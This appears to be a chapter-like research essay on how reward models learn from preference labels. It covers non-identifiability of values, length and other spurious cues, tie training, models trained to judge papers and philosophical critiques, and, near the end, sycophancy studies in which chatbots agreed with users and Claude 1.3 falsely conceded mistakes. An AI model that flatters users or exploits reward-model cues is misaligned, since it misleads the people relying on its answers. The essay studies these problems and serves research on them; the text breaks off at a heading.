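Scores that predict raters' choices perfectly may still differ from the standard the raters would endorse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer that person's values. They modelled the person's behaviour using a reward function, which represents the values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A woman who takes an umbrella whenever it rains may want to stay dry and plan well, or she may want to get wet and plan as badly as possible.

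Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify her values. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes her values and the planner that turns them into actions. The shortest descriptions include one in which she values doing exactly what she does, and one in which she values nothing and simply acts this way. A description with reversed values is hardly longer than the real one, because adding two minus signs turns a program for the real values and planner into a program for their opposites. They concluded that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot supply. Their argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

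Their results are about actions in an environment, and they did not study labelled pairs. But choosing a label is also behaviour, and the problem of reversed values carries over directly. Let $b$ stand for how reliably raters follow their own values:

$$P(y_1 > y_2) = \sigma\big(b\,[r(y_1)-r(y_2)]\big)$$

Changing the sign of both $b$ and $r$ leaves the probability unchanged. Developers exclude the reversed solution by taking $b$ to be positive, which assumes that raters tend to choose what they think is better. This is a safe assumption because raters, unlike the woman with the umbrella, are instructed to do so and can explain how they understood the instructions.

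A milder version of the problem is harder to dismiss. Suppose that raters' choices fit a score with a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on a confident tone. They may value a confident tone because it makes advice easier to follow, or it may have misled them. The labels would be the same in both cases. The difference doesn't matter if a reward model only has to predict raters' choices, but it does if the model has to apply their standard. Developers then have to rely on further assumptions, for example that raters' choices are more trustworthy after long thought than when made in a hurry. Armstrong and Mindermann thought that people must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

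### An example with two features

The difficulty with surface cues can arise even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose a reward model scores each output by a weighted sum of its quality and length. In one comparison, the preferred output is ahead by 1 unit of quality and 1 unit of length, and in another by 2 units of each. The table shows the probability that the model assigns to the output listed as ahead in these comparisons, and in two of other kinds, for three choices of weights.

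| Difference in (quality, length) | Quality only: weights (1, 0) | Length only: weights (0, 1) | Half each: weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (2, 2) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, −1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

On the pairs where quality and length rise together, the gap in scores is 1 or 2 for all three models, so their predictions are identical. Any other weights that add up to 1 would fit equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not narrow the choice. A pair with a difference of (1, −1) distinguishes the models because the better output is the shorter one, which makes it a separating pair. With more features, the comparisons have to vary in more independent ways to determine all the weights.

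The pair that differs only in length, (0, 1), also distinguishes the models, and in one respect it is more informative. If raters who never err prefer the better, shorter output in the (1, −1) pair, this shows only that quality counts for more than length, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are still possible. If they find the two outputs in the (0, 1) pair equally good, length must count for nothing.

When several sets of weights fit the comparisons, training still settles on one. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to the differences between its outputs. If both weights start at zero and quality and length always differ by the same amount, the weights grow together and end at 0.5 each. But if the model represents length on a scale three times as large, the weight on length grows three times as fast and is multiplied by values three times as large. Once the model fits the labels, quality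 accounts for 0.1 of each unit of the gap between the outputs' scores and length for 0.9, even though the comparisons and raters are the same and only the model's starting representation has changed.

### What clear-cut pairs leave out

Careful curators often prefer pairs with an obvious winner because those labels are the most reliable, but this may lead them to discard the pairs that distinguish the standard from its cues. They would drop pairs of equal quality first, since these have no clear winner. They might also drop pairs in which the better output is shorter, if raters are even slightly drawn to length. If raters put a weight of 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on length, and the outputs differ by the same amount on both, 73% of raters choose the better output when it is longer, but only 60% do when it is shorter. A rule that keeps pairs with at least 70% agreement would keep the pairs in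 which the better output is longer and drop those in which it is shorter.

Filtering with a model can have the same effect. If a preliminary reward model has learned to favour longer answers, the labels that most strongly contradict its predictions will include correct ones that prefer good, short answers. Removing these as likely errors would make the remaining data look cleaner and leave less evidence against relying on length.

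Curators can restore what such filters remove by adding separating pairs or ties.

### Training on ties

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proposed adding ties, which are pairs of equally good outputs, to the training data and choosing the "winner" of each at random, without changing the loss formula. Suppose one output is longer and the model scores it 0.5 higher, which gives it a 0.62 probability of being preferred. Training pushes the weight on length up with a strength of 0.38 when the longer output is labeled the winner, and down with a strength of 0.62 when the shorter one is. On average, the weight falls until the model scores the two outputs equally. The weight on quality is unaffected, because the outputs don't differ in quality.

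Moya and colleagues also offered a theory of why ordinary comparisons lead to reliance on cues. They treated the score as a weighted sum of fixed features and replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate when gaps are small. The best weights $\theta$ then satisfy

$$\Sigma\,\theta = 2\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference between preferred and rejected outputs on each feature, and $\Sigma$ records how large those differences are and how they vary together. (This is the version for a reward model that starts with all its weights at zero.) A cue can gain weight because preferred outputs have more of it on average, or because its differences go along with differences in quality. Moya and colleagues proved that if either is true, the cue's weight is not zero except in special cases where the two effects cancel exactly. They concluded that more data of the same kind does not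 remove the reliance.

Because of this exception, the theorem doesn't show that cues must survive unlimited data and training. If raters choose exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts from quality alone, and the data include separating pairs, the full loss is lowest when length has a weight of zero. In the example, only a quality weight of 1 and a length weight of 0 fit all three pairs, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, −1). The theorem is a better guide to training that stops early or stays close to its starting point. If the better output wins each of those pairs, their differences add up to (4, 2), so after the first step length has half as much weight as quality. Only further training can remove that weight. The theory also assumes that features stay fixed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that theorems about training in which features hardly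 change may not explain how networks learn features.

The experiments suggest that more data can fail to help in practice. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial comparisons in which surface cues closely matched quality, then tested it with the relation reversed. It chose the better output about 25% of the time, and did no better with 128,000 training pairs than with 2,000. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy rose to about 70%, although ties made little difference when the training set was small.

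They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to recommend one of two hotels. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, using the same form of loss as a reward model but without training one separately. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the street number, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. They also trained some models on near-ties, which made up 30% of those models' data. In the high-contrast ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most favourable irrelevant details and the other had the least favourable. In the low-contrast ties, these details followed the small remaining difference in quality.

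| Accuracy when irrelevant details | Follow quality, as in training | Are unrelated to quality | Run against quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

All three models did about equally well on data like the training set. The two sets of ties were the same size, so the extra 10 points on the hardest test came from the contrast, not the amount of data. Ties raised accuracy on that test by 11 points even when they made up only 10% of the data.

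A model that is already indifferent between two outputs, though, learns nothing from a tie between them. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore used a model trained only on ordinary comparisons to score the outputs in a pool of ties, and kept the ties with the largest score gaps. Accuracy on hotels with reversed details was 92.1% with 500 ties selected this way, compared with 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random. In a second task, the safer of two answers was always preferred and usually contained more emojis. When the emojis were reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

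The researchers could make these ties only because they knew the cue and could swap the irrelevant hotel details or delete the emojis. Three of them worked on both papers, the language model was small, and the cues were planted. They have not yet shown that ties remove the harder-to-isolate cues that arise in ordinary preference data.

Ties could also reduce a model's reliance on cues that nobody has identified. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the researchers behind the original paper, explains that the outputs in a varied collection of ties will differ in many such features, which gives ties an advantage over separating pairs. Separating pairs have more effect per example, but too many of them can teach a model to dislike length. Ties don't have this problem, since their loss is lowest when length has no weight. Developers could collect ties by letting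 raters declare two outputs equally good. The researchers' impression is that some companies already do this and then discard the ties. Developers could also have a language model change many features of an output without changing its quality, then ask raters to confirm that the quality is the same.

This use of ties depends on whether raters can recognise equal quality. In the discussion of the post, a critic described raters who judge by what looks good at a glance. Developers who want to correct this may only be able to tell what looks good after careful study, and that judgement can share many of the same errors. The researchers agreed that ties cannot take a model beyond the most careful judgement available, though ties can reduce its reliance on hasty judgement. This is because ties reflect the raters' own weights. In the earlier example, raters who put 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on length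 will call two outputs equal when one is 3 units better and 7 units shorter. A model that learns to score such outputs equally learns the raters' weights, including their preference for length.

### What a pretrained model brings

Those who trust examples can reply that a pretrained model doesn't start with every set of weights equally likely, because pretraining may already have taught it to favour quality over length. Suppose the odds start at ten to one in favour of quality. Pairs whose differences in quality and length are (1, 1) or (2, 2) are equally likely under both explanations, so the odds stay at ten to one however many there are. A (1, −1) pair in which the better output wins multiplies the odds by 2.7. A good prior (the model's expectations before training on the comparisons) can therefore favour the right standard when the comparisons fit both, but those comparisons won't correct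 a bad prior.

The reply also partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough. A pretrained model has more than that. People often write about one another's mistakes, for instance when they say that a confident witness swayed a jury, and a model trained on such writing may have learned the shared assumptions about error that an observer of behaviour lacks.

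For this to work, the model has to represent quality roughly as competent raters understand it, and more prominently than the cues that accompany it. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* gives some support to this picture. There is evidence that language models represent many features in a simple form, and a short period of further training may reduce the loss most easily by reweighting features the model already has. But training can reweight length or fluency just as easily as quality.

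The hotel experiment is a small test of the reply, because the model was pretrained. Despite its prior, the model learned to give weight to irrelevant details, but it still chose the better hotel 64% of the time when those details favoured the other one. People do associate some of the details, such as membership of a premium chain, with good hotels, so the prior may have favoured them too. A larger model might distinguish them from quality more successfully, but Moya and colleagues did not test one.

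## Experiments that trained models to judge research ideas and arguments

The researchers in the hotel experiment decided in advance what made one hotel better than another, which nobody can do for research ideas or philosophical arguments. Three groups have nevertheless trained models to judge them. One took its labels from citations, another from the journals that published the work, and the third from a few researchers who read and rated each argument. All three found that training greatly improved accuracy on held-out examples. A model could improve as much by learning a surface cue, so the first two tests described earlier matter more. They check whether a model agrees with competent raters on new kinds of case, and whether it changes its verdict when, and only when, a relevant feature changes.

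### Predicting citations

Tong and colleagues started from 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from 2024 or earlier. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as the better one, so nobody had to read the papers to label them. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count, so a paper with 100 citations could not be paired with one that had 80. This produced 720,341 comparisons, 83% of them in physics.

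They used the comparisons to train eight open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, and called the results Scientific Judge. Each is a generative reward model. It receives two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper that it expects to have more citations. Training used reinforcement learning instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. The model answers each comparison eight times, and an answer earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it names the right paper and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

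$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, training favours any reasoning that leads to the right paper, including reasoning about what is fashionable.

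The main test consisted of 1,000 comparisons between papers that were not in the training data. The papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count, a wider gap than in training. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and the difference of 11 comparisons could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), while the trained model was better in mathematics and in physics, the source of most of its training data. Larger models gained less from training but were more accurate after it. Within one Qwen series, the model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 56.6 percentage points and reached 61.9%, while the one with 32 billion gained 18 points and reached 81.5%.

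Random guessing would score 25% on this test rather than 50%, because Tong and colleagues showed every pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and counted a verdict as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. A model that always picked the first paper would score zero. The smallest Qwen model scored 5.3% before training, so it must usually have picked a different paper when the order changed or given no usable answer. Much of its rise to 61.9% therefore came from answering more consistently.

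The same may be true of the larger model, Qwen3-30B. Before training, it chose the right paper in both orders for 69.7% of pairs. Between 69.7% and 84.9% of its individual verdicts were therefore correct, depending on how many of the remaining pairs it got right in one order. After training, the range was 82.7% to 91.4%. The two ranges overlap, so these scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the 13-point gain came from better judgement and how much from more consistent choices. Consistency has some value of its own, because a competent rater would ignore the order of the papers.

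### New years, fields and measures

Tong and colleagues then tested the trained models on material that differed from the training data. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B, under the same rule about order.

| What decided the better paper | Comparisons | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
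| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The model might have remembered how some papers fared, if they appeared in its pretraining text, but this cannot explain the whole result. Accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 81.4%, on papers that appeared between September and December 2025, after the release of the untrained model. Tong and colleagues counted those papers' citations in July 2026, less than a year after publication, so this test shows only that the model can predict early citations. They want it to predict lasting impact, and they concede that some important papers attract few citations at first.

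The evidence on whether training transfers to new fields is mixed. Training Qwen3-30B only on computer science raised its accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, about two fifths of the gain from training on all fields, which raised it to 81.2%. Qwen2.5-32B was almost as accurate in physics after training on computer science alone (79.1%) as after training on all fields (79.4%). Transfer between fields therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the labels. The gain in biology was smaller than in the other tests and amounts to nine more pairs judged correctly out of 160.

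The conference scores come closest to testing agreement with competent raters, because reviewers gave them after reading the submissions. The model's 88.5% accuracy is impressive given that it trained only on citations, but Tong and colleagues used only submissions whose average score was in the top or bottom 10% for their year, and they paired high scorers with low scorers at random. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The trained model can evidently tell very good submissions from very bad ones, but the untrained model could already do so in most cases. Editors and funders more often have to choose between ideas of similar quality, and this test includes few such choices.

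The online attention score counts mentions in news, social media, policy documents, patents and blogs. Tong and colleagues say it measures attention, not quality. A model that had learned which topics are popular would do well on it too, so the gain is weak evidence of scientific judgement.

### What the controls rule out

A model could predict citations from signs of a famous author or a popular topic. To test for this, Tong and colleagues collected 541 comparisons between papers linked to the same computer scientist, from the same subfield and three-month period. They collected another 245 between papers with abstracts close in topic, as measured by a separate language model. On both sets, training still improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

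These controls make fame and broad topic unlikely as the main explanation, but other differences remain, such as how many people a paper is useful to. One of a researcher's papers may offer a tool that thousands of people can use, while another solves a hard problem that interests thirty. A model that recognises the first kind of paper has learned something real about science, but it would still rank that paper higher if the second were better work. In the example of the model's reasoning that Tong and colleagues print, it ranked a paper on an optimisation algorithm above one on generating training data, on the grounds that methods for handling data change quickly and algorithms stay useful for longer.

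The model's behaviour is consistent with what its labels reward. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it is expected to receive over all future years, and a model's judgement as its accuracy in ranking papers by that total. By this definition, a model that forecast citations perfectly would have perfect judgement. Whether it would also have good taste depends on how closely citations follow merit, which can't be determined from any of the comparisons.

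There is little evidence on the second test. Training made the models' verdicts depend less on the order in which the papers were presented, which is irrelevant. But all the comparisons are between existing papers, which differ in many ways at once. Weakening the idea in an abstract while keeping its topic and style would show more directly whether the verdict depends on the idea.

### Predicting the tier of a journal

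Gong and colleagues used journals' publication decisions as labels instead of citations. They object that citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and are unavailable to a reviewer deciding whether an idea deserves attention. For each of eight social sciences, they sorted journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited) and gave every article its journal's tier. In management, the researchers assigned 19 journals themselves and consulted colleagues about doubtful cases. In the other fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the researchers checked the nominations against published rankings and citation statistics, so citations still have some influence on these labels.

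A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, authors and journal. According to the paper, the pitches also leave out methods, but the language model was told to include the study's approach, and one sample pitch mentions a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. A model that reads the pitches can therefore still use a study's design as evidence of its tier.

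Gong and colleagues trained on single pitches labeled with their tiers, using 4,479 in management and between 2,094 and 5,593 in each of the other fields. Unlike a comparison, which shows only which of two ideas is better, a tier label also shows where the field's journals set the boundaries between tiers. They used direct fine-tuning, in which the model names the tier immediately and training raises the probability of the correct name.

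The researchers tested the models on articles that appeared after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Two frontier models, which are among the most capable general models available, averaged about 32% across the fields without this training. In management, the researchers also recruited people to judge the same 120 pitches.

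| Judge of the management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Best of the eleven frontier models | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Each rated eight pitches, so a pitch had about three ratings on average. The votes on 31 pitches were tied, and the 41.6% figure covers only the other 89.

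The survey asked the experts to rate the quality of each idea as "Top", "Top−", "Good" or "Fair". Gong and colleagues then scored these ratings against the journal's tier, so an expert who recognised a good idea in a modest journal was marked wrong, as was one who found a leading journal's article dull. The fine-tuned model had seen thousands of pitches with their tiers, but the experts had not. The experts' ratings suggest that they disagreed more about the boundaries between tiers than about the order of the ideas. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.05 for choosing the same tier but 0.31 on a measure that treats neighbouring tiers as near misses. These details affect what it means for a model to beat the panel.

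The frontier models also had trouble with the boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used "limited". They did much better at choosing the better of two pitches, which requires no boundaries. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 78.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning did so 76.0% of the time. A GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on tiers chose correctly 84.3% of the time, though it had never trained on pairs. Its lead over the best model without fine-tuning was 5.6 points, compared with 16 points on the four-tier test. Fine-tuning had improved its ordering of ideas, but much of its advantage on the four-tier test came from learning how journals distribute work among the tiers.

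### Taste or the habits of journals

Gong and colleagues argue that the models learned more than surface cues, because if cues were enough, untrained models would not be close to chance. This argument is weak, because an untrained model doesn't know which cues go with which tier in this collection of journals, and fine-tuning is a good way to teach it. A pitch's subject or genre could sometimes reveal the tier without any judgement of the idea. The lowest tier is defined to include regional and specialised journals and those that belong only loosely to the field. The sociology collection contained journals on tourism and hospitality, and the psychology collection contained journals that mainly publish reviews of earlier work. Gong and colleagues left out such journals in separate checks but kept them in the main sets.

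They also found that the fine-tuned models were more accurate when they were more confident, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Across the eight fields, the models' most confident tenth of verdicts were 94.6% accurate on average. That would help an editor sort submissions quickly, but a model that had learned to recognise hospitality research would also be confident and right about it. The fine-tuned management models also agreed with one another far more than the experts did. This fits the idea that examples convey a common standard, but it would also follow if the models had found the same cues.

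Gong and colleagues ran a better test by shortening the pitches. They gave two of the management models a statement of 40 to 60 words instead of the full pitch, which removed much of the theoretical framing and the claims about contribution. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano, which had been slightly more accurate on the full pitches, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Critics of learning from comparisons would expect such a difference to appear once the material changes. The result favours the larger model, which evidently needed little of the framing. The test is still limited, since the shorter text may also omit things that a fair judge would want to know.

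The models trained on management did poorly in other fields. Averaged over the seven other fields, GPT-4.1 scored 37.9%, and Qwen3-4B, the best model in management, scored 32.4%, about the same as untrained frontier models. If the models had learned to recognise a good research question in general, they should have kept more of their accuracy in fields such as sociology or economics. The fields may have different standards, but then a reward model of this kind would need new labels for each field.

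The age of the training data had a smaller effect. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent management pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones. The older training set was also smaller, with 3,368 pitches, so age may not explain the whole difference. The model trained on older articles rated about 50% too many pitches exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to journals having become more selective.

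Even a model with a perfect score could misjudge ideas, because the labels reflect journals' decisions about finished papers. Those decisions also depend on the data, the analysis and the writing, most of which the pitch omits. The collection also contains no rejected work. The models have learned to predict where published articles appeared, which is some evidence of the value of the articles' ideas.

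### Direct fine-tuning and trained reasoning

Gong and colleagues also used the management labels to train models that reason before they answer. They rewarded a verdict for how close it came to the right tier, and required it to match the tier that the written reasoning supported. These models scored 40.3%, better than the average frontier model but well below the 55.0% to 59.2% scored by the models trained to name the tier directly. Untrained models gained nothing from reasoning either. Across all eight fields, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with extended reasoning and 32.3% without it.

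The researchers take this as a sign that the standard is tacit, so that a model loses part of its judgement by putting it into words. The results of Tong and colleagues allow a simpler explanation. They also trained models to reason before giving a verdict, and found large gains with about 160 times as many examples as Gong and colleagues had in management. Reasoning may need more data, or it may work better for choosing between two papers than among four tiers. So far, one method of training models to reason has done worse on one set of labels. Finding out why would require training models with and without reasoning on the same comparisons.

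### How researchers rated philosophical arguments

For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) judged every item themselves, which is slower than using citations or journal tiers that scientists already produce for other reasons. Their dataset, which they later named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and ratings of the critiques. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Nobody knows the right answers to most of these questions, but the researchers thought that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether an argument for it is good.

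One of the position texts gives an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. According to another critique, the second premise is really a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave each critique an overall rating from 0 to 1. The first critique received 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second received 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the first critique 0.9.

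The raters used a rubric to give each critique an overall rating and to score how central the point under attack was to the position, how strongly the critique attacked it, how much of the critique was correct, how clear it was, how much of it was irrelevant, and whether it kept to one issue. Rating even a short text and critique took 5 to 15 minutes. The raters could not see who had written a critique, though they could often tell when a language model had. When two raters disagreed widely, they discussed the case and could add a revised rating.

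The September 2025 version of the dataset had 951 rated critiques and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings for the August 2026 version. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique in both versions.

A model that learns from these labels may therefore learn one person's standard. To see how far others shared it, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate about 50 critiques independently and then discuss them for seven to eight hours. They asked the raters to change their minds only for reasons related to the arguments. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. Most of the early ones had come from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a critique needs. In one case, the raters largely agreed on the strength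 of a critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. This supports the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, at least among a few researchers with similar interests.

The ratings remain noisy, which limits the score any model can reach. In the index of 2026, a score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect agreement with the human ratings. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the disagreements between raters that an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. They found that the best models were still well below that in August 2026, and loosely expected them to approach it in about a year. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the rest comes from tests of decision theory and of whether a model's opinions are consistent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The decision-theory test probably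 inflates the leading models' scores, since one of them answers 98% of its questions correctly.

### Reasoning about arguments

Another measure suits reward models better, because it depends only on how a model orders critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques, the error is zero if the model ranks them as the human rater did, and otherwise it is the difference between the human ratings, so misordering two critiques with similar ratings adds little error. Suppose the rater gave three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A model that swaps the last two makes an error of 0.4 on one pair and none on the other two, for an average of 0.13. In the 2025 version, where many positions had only weak critiques, the average error was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for the best model, GPT-5.

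In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that extended reasoning made little difference on this measure. It reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes were within the margin of uncertainty. They suggested that companies had trained the models' reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill did not carry over to this task. The models without extended reasoning could still write out an analysis before their ratings, so the experiment compared more reasoning with less.

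*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, reports a sharper comparison, in which models rated philosophical critiques either immediately or after reasoning. The error of Qwen 3.6-27B was 0.1082 without reasoning and 0.0997 with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, reasoning cut the error by nearly a quarter, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. The comparison is small, and it is slightly uneven for Opus because the researchers averaged three ratings in one condition and eight in the other. Still, it counts against any general rule that models judge worse when they have to put their judgement into words, although reasoning had not helped on the journal tiers.

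### A judge trained on a few hundred ratings

The main purpose of the post was to find out whether the LMCA ratings could train a better judge. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to give each critique a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning. This let them train on the ratings alone, since hardly any came with written explanations. The model gives each digit $k$ a probability $p_k$, and its rating is the average digit that these probabilities imply. Training compares them with a bell-shaped target $q_k$ centred on the human rating $\mu$:

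$$L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k, \qquad q_k \propto e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Training therefore penalized the model slightly for putting probability on digits near the expert's rating and heavily for putting it on distant ones. If training had used only the average, the model could have matched a rating halfway between 0 and 1 by giving half its probability to 0 and half to 1.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. The error on the test set fell every time, even though one of the training sets contained only 343 critiques. Training closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Opus 4.8, which remained the better judge. People who trust examples would predict this kind of result, since a capable model improved after seeing a small number of careful judgements. According to the post, too, the result is a sign that models can already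 judge such arguments better than they do by default.

Most of the improvement was in recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert rated 58 model-written critiques 0.1 or less. The original model rated 29% of them 0.9 or more, and after training it rated none that high. Among 42 equally bad critiques by people, the share fell from 10% to zero.

Unfortunately, this is also where a surface cue would be most useful. Cooper and colleagues warned that model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and that their own long critiques are almost always strong. A judge could therefore improve by marking down critiques that sound model-written. The original model may have made the opposite mistake and rewarded fluent, confident prose. The selection of critiques may also have exaggerated the original model's failures, because the dataset's creators used other models to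 choose model-written critiques, including some that those models had wrongly rated highly.

To test for such cues, the researchers rewrote the critiques and also translated them into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage on the rewrites, so it had not simply memorised the wording of its training examples. But the model's ratings had hardly changed with the wording even before training, when it was giving top marks to junk. Ignoring the wording is therefore necessary for good judgement but not sufficient. Rewriting would also leave some cues in place, such as the kind of objection that language models tend to raise.

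The results in Mandarin were less consistent. On two of the five divisions of the data, the trained model did worse than the original. The researchers suspected that three passes through the data were too few, so they trained the model for twelve passes on the fourth division.

| Error on the fourth division | Original model | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
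| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Longer training halved the original error in English, although the researchers had set aside a quarter of the training positions and used only 262 critiques. The error in Mandarin was almost as low, which is good evidence that little of the improvement on this fourth division depended on features of English prose. It is weaker evidence about the two divisions that had gone wrong, because the fourth was not one of them. Its error in Mandarin had already fallen after three passes.

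The fine-tuned judge has passed part of the second test, since its ratings mostly stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter. There is less evidence on the first test, because the held-out critiques are the same kind of text as the training critiques, come from the same dataset, and were rated by the same small group. Rating a referee's report or a research proposal would test the judge on a new kind of case.

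The rewrites and translations also don't test whether the rating changes when the reasoning does, which is half of the second test. The dataset already contains material for that. The two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia begin with almost the same sentence and differ mainly in which premise they blame, so a judge must work out which premise is at fault to rate both correctly.

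## What reward models learn in place of quality

The models in those experiments each learned from labels on one kind of text, such as research pitches or philosophical critiques. Most reward models learn from users' or hired raters' comparisons between chatbot answers to all sorts of requests. Researchers studying what models learn from such comparisons identified two problems early on.

### Length and agreement with the user

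Reward models have learned to rely on length in place of quality. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) cites several studies, including *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), that replaced the reward model with a simpler measure of surface features. The resulting policies were often almost as good as those trained with the original reward models, which may therefore have contributed little beyond those features. The evaluators may also have favoured longer answers, which would have hidden the problem.

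The other was agreement with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. Chatbots of the time gave an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers.

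To find out whether comparisons encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, an early collection by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two outputs in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful they were, how assertive, and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

$$P(A > B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

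$\phi_i$ is 1 if output $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if output $B$ does, and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. This formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same collection, predicted about 72% correctly.

Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which output was chosen, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an output more likely to be chosen. The two conflict only when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models then usually chose the truthful answer, but sometimes preferred a well-written one that confirmed the user's mistake.

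The success of the 23 features doesn't mean that the labels were shallow, because truthfulness is part of quality and GPT-4 had to use some judgement to assess it. The method also could not reveal a cue the researchers had not thought to include.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

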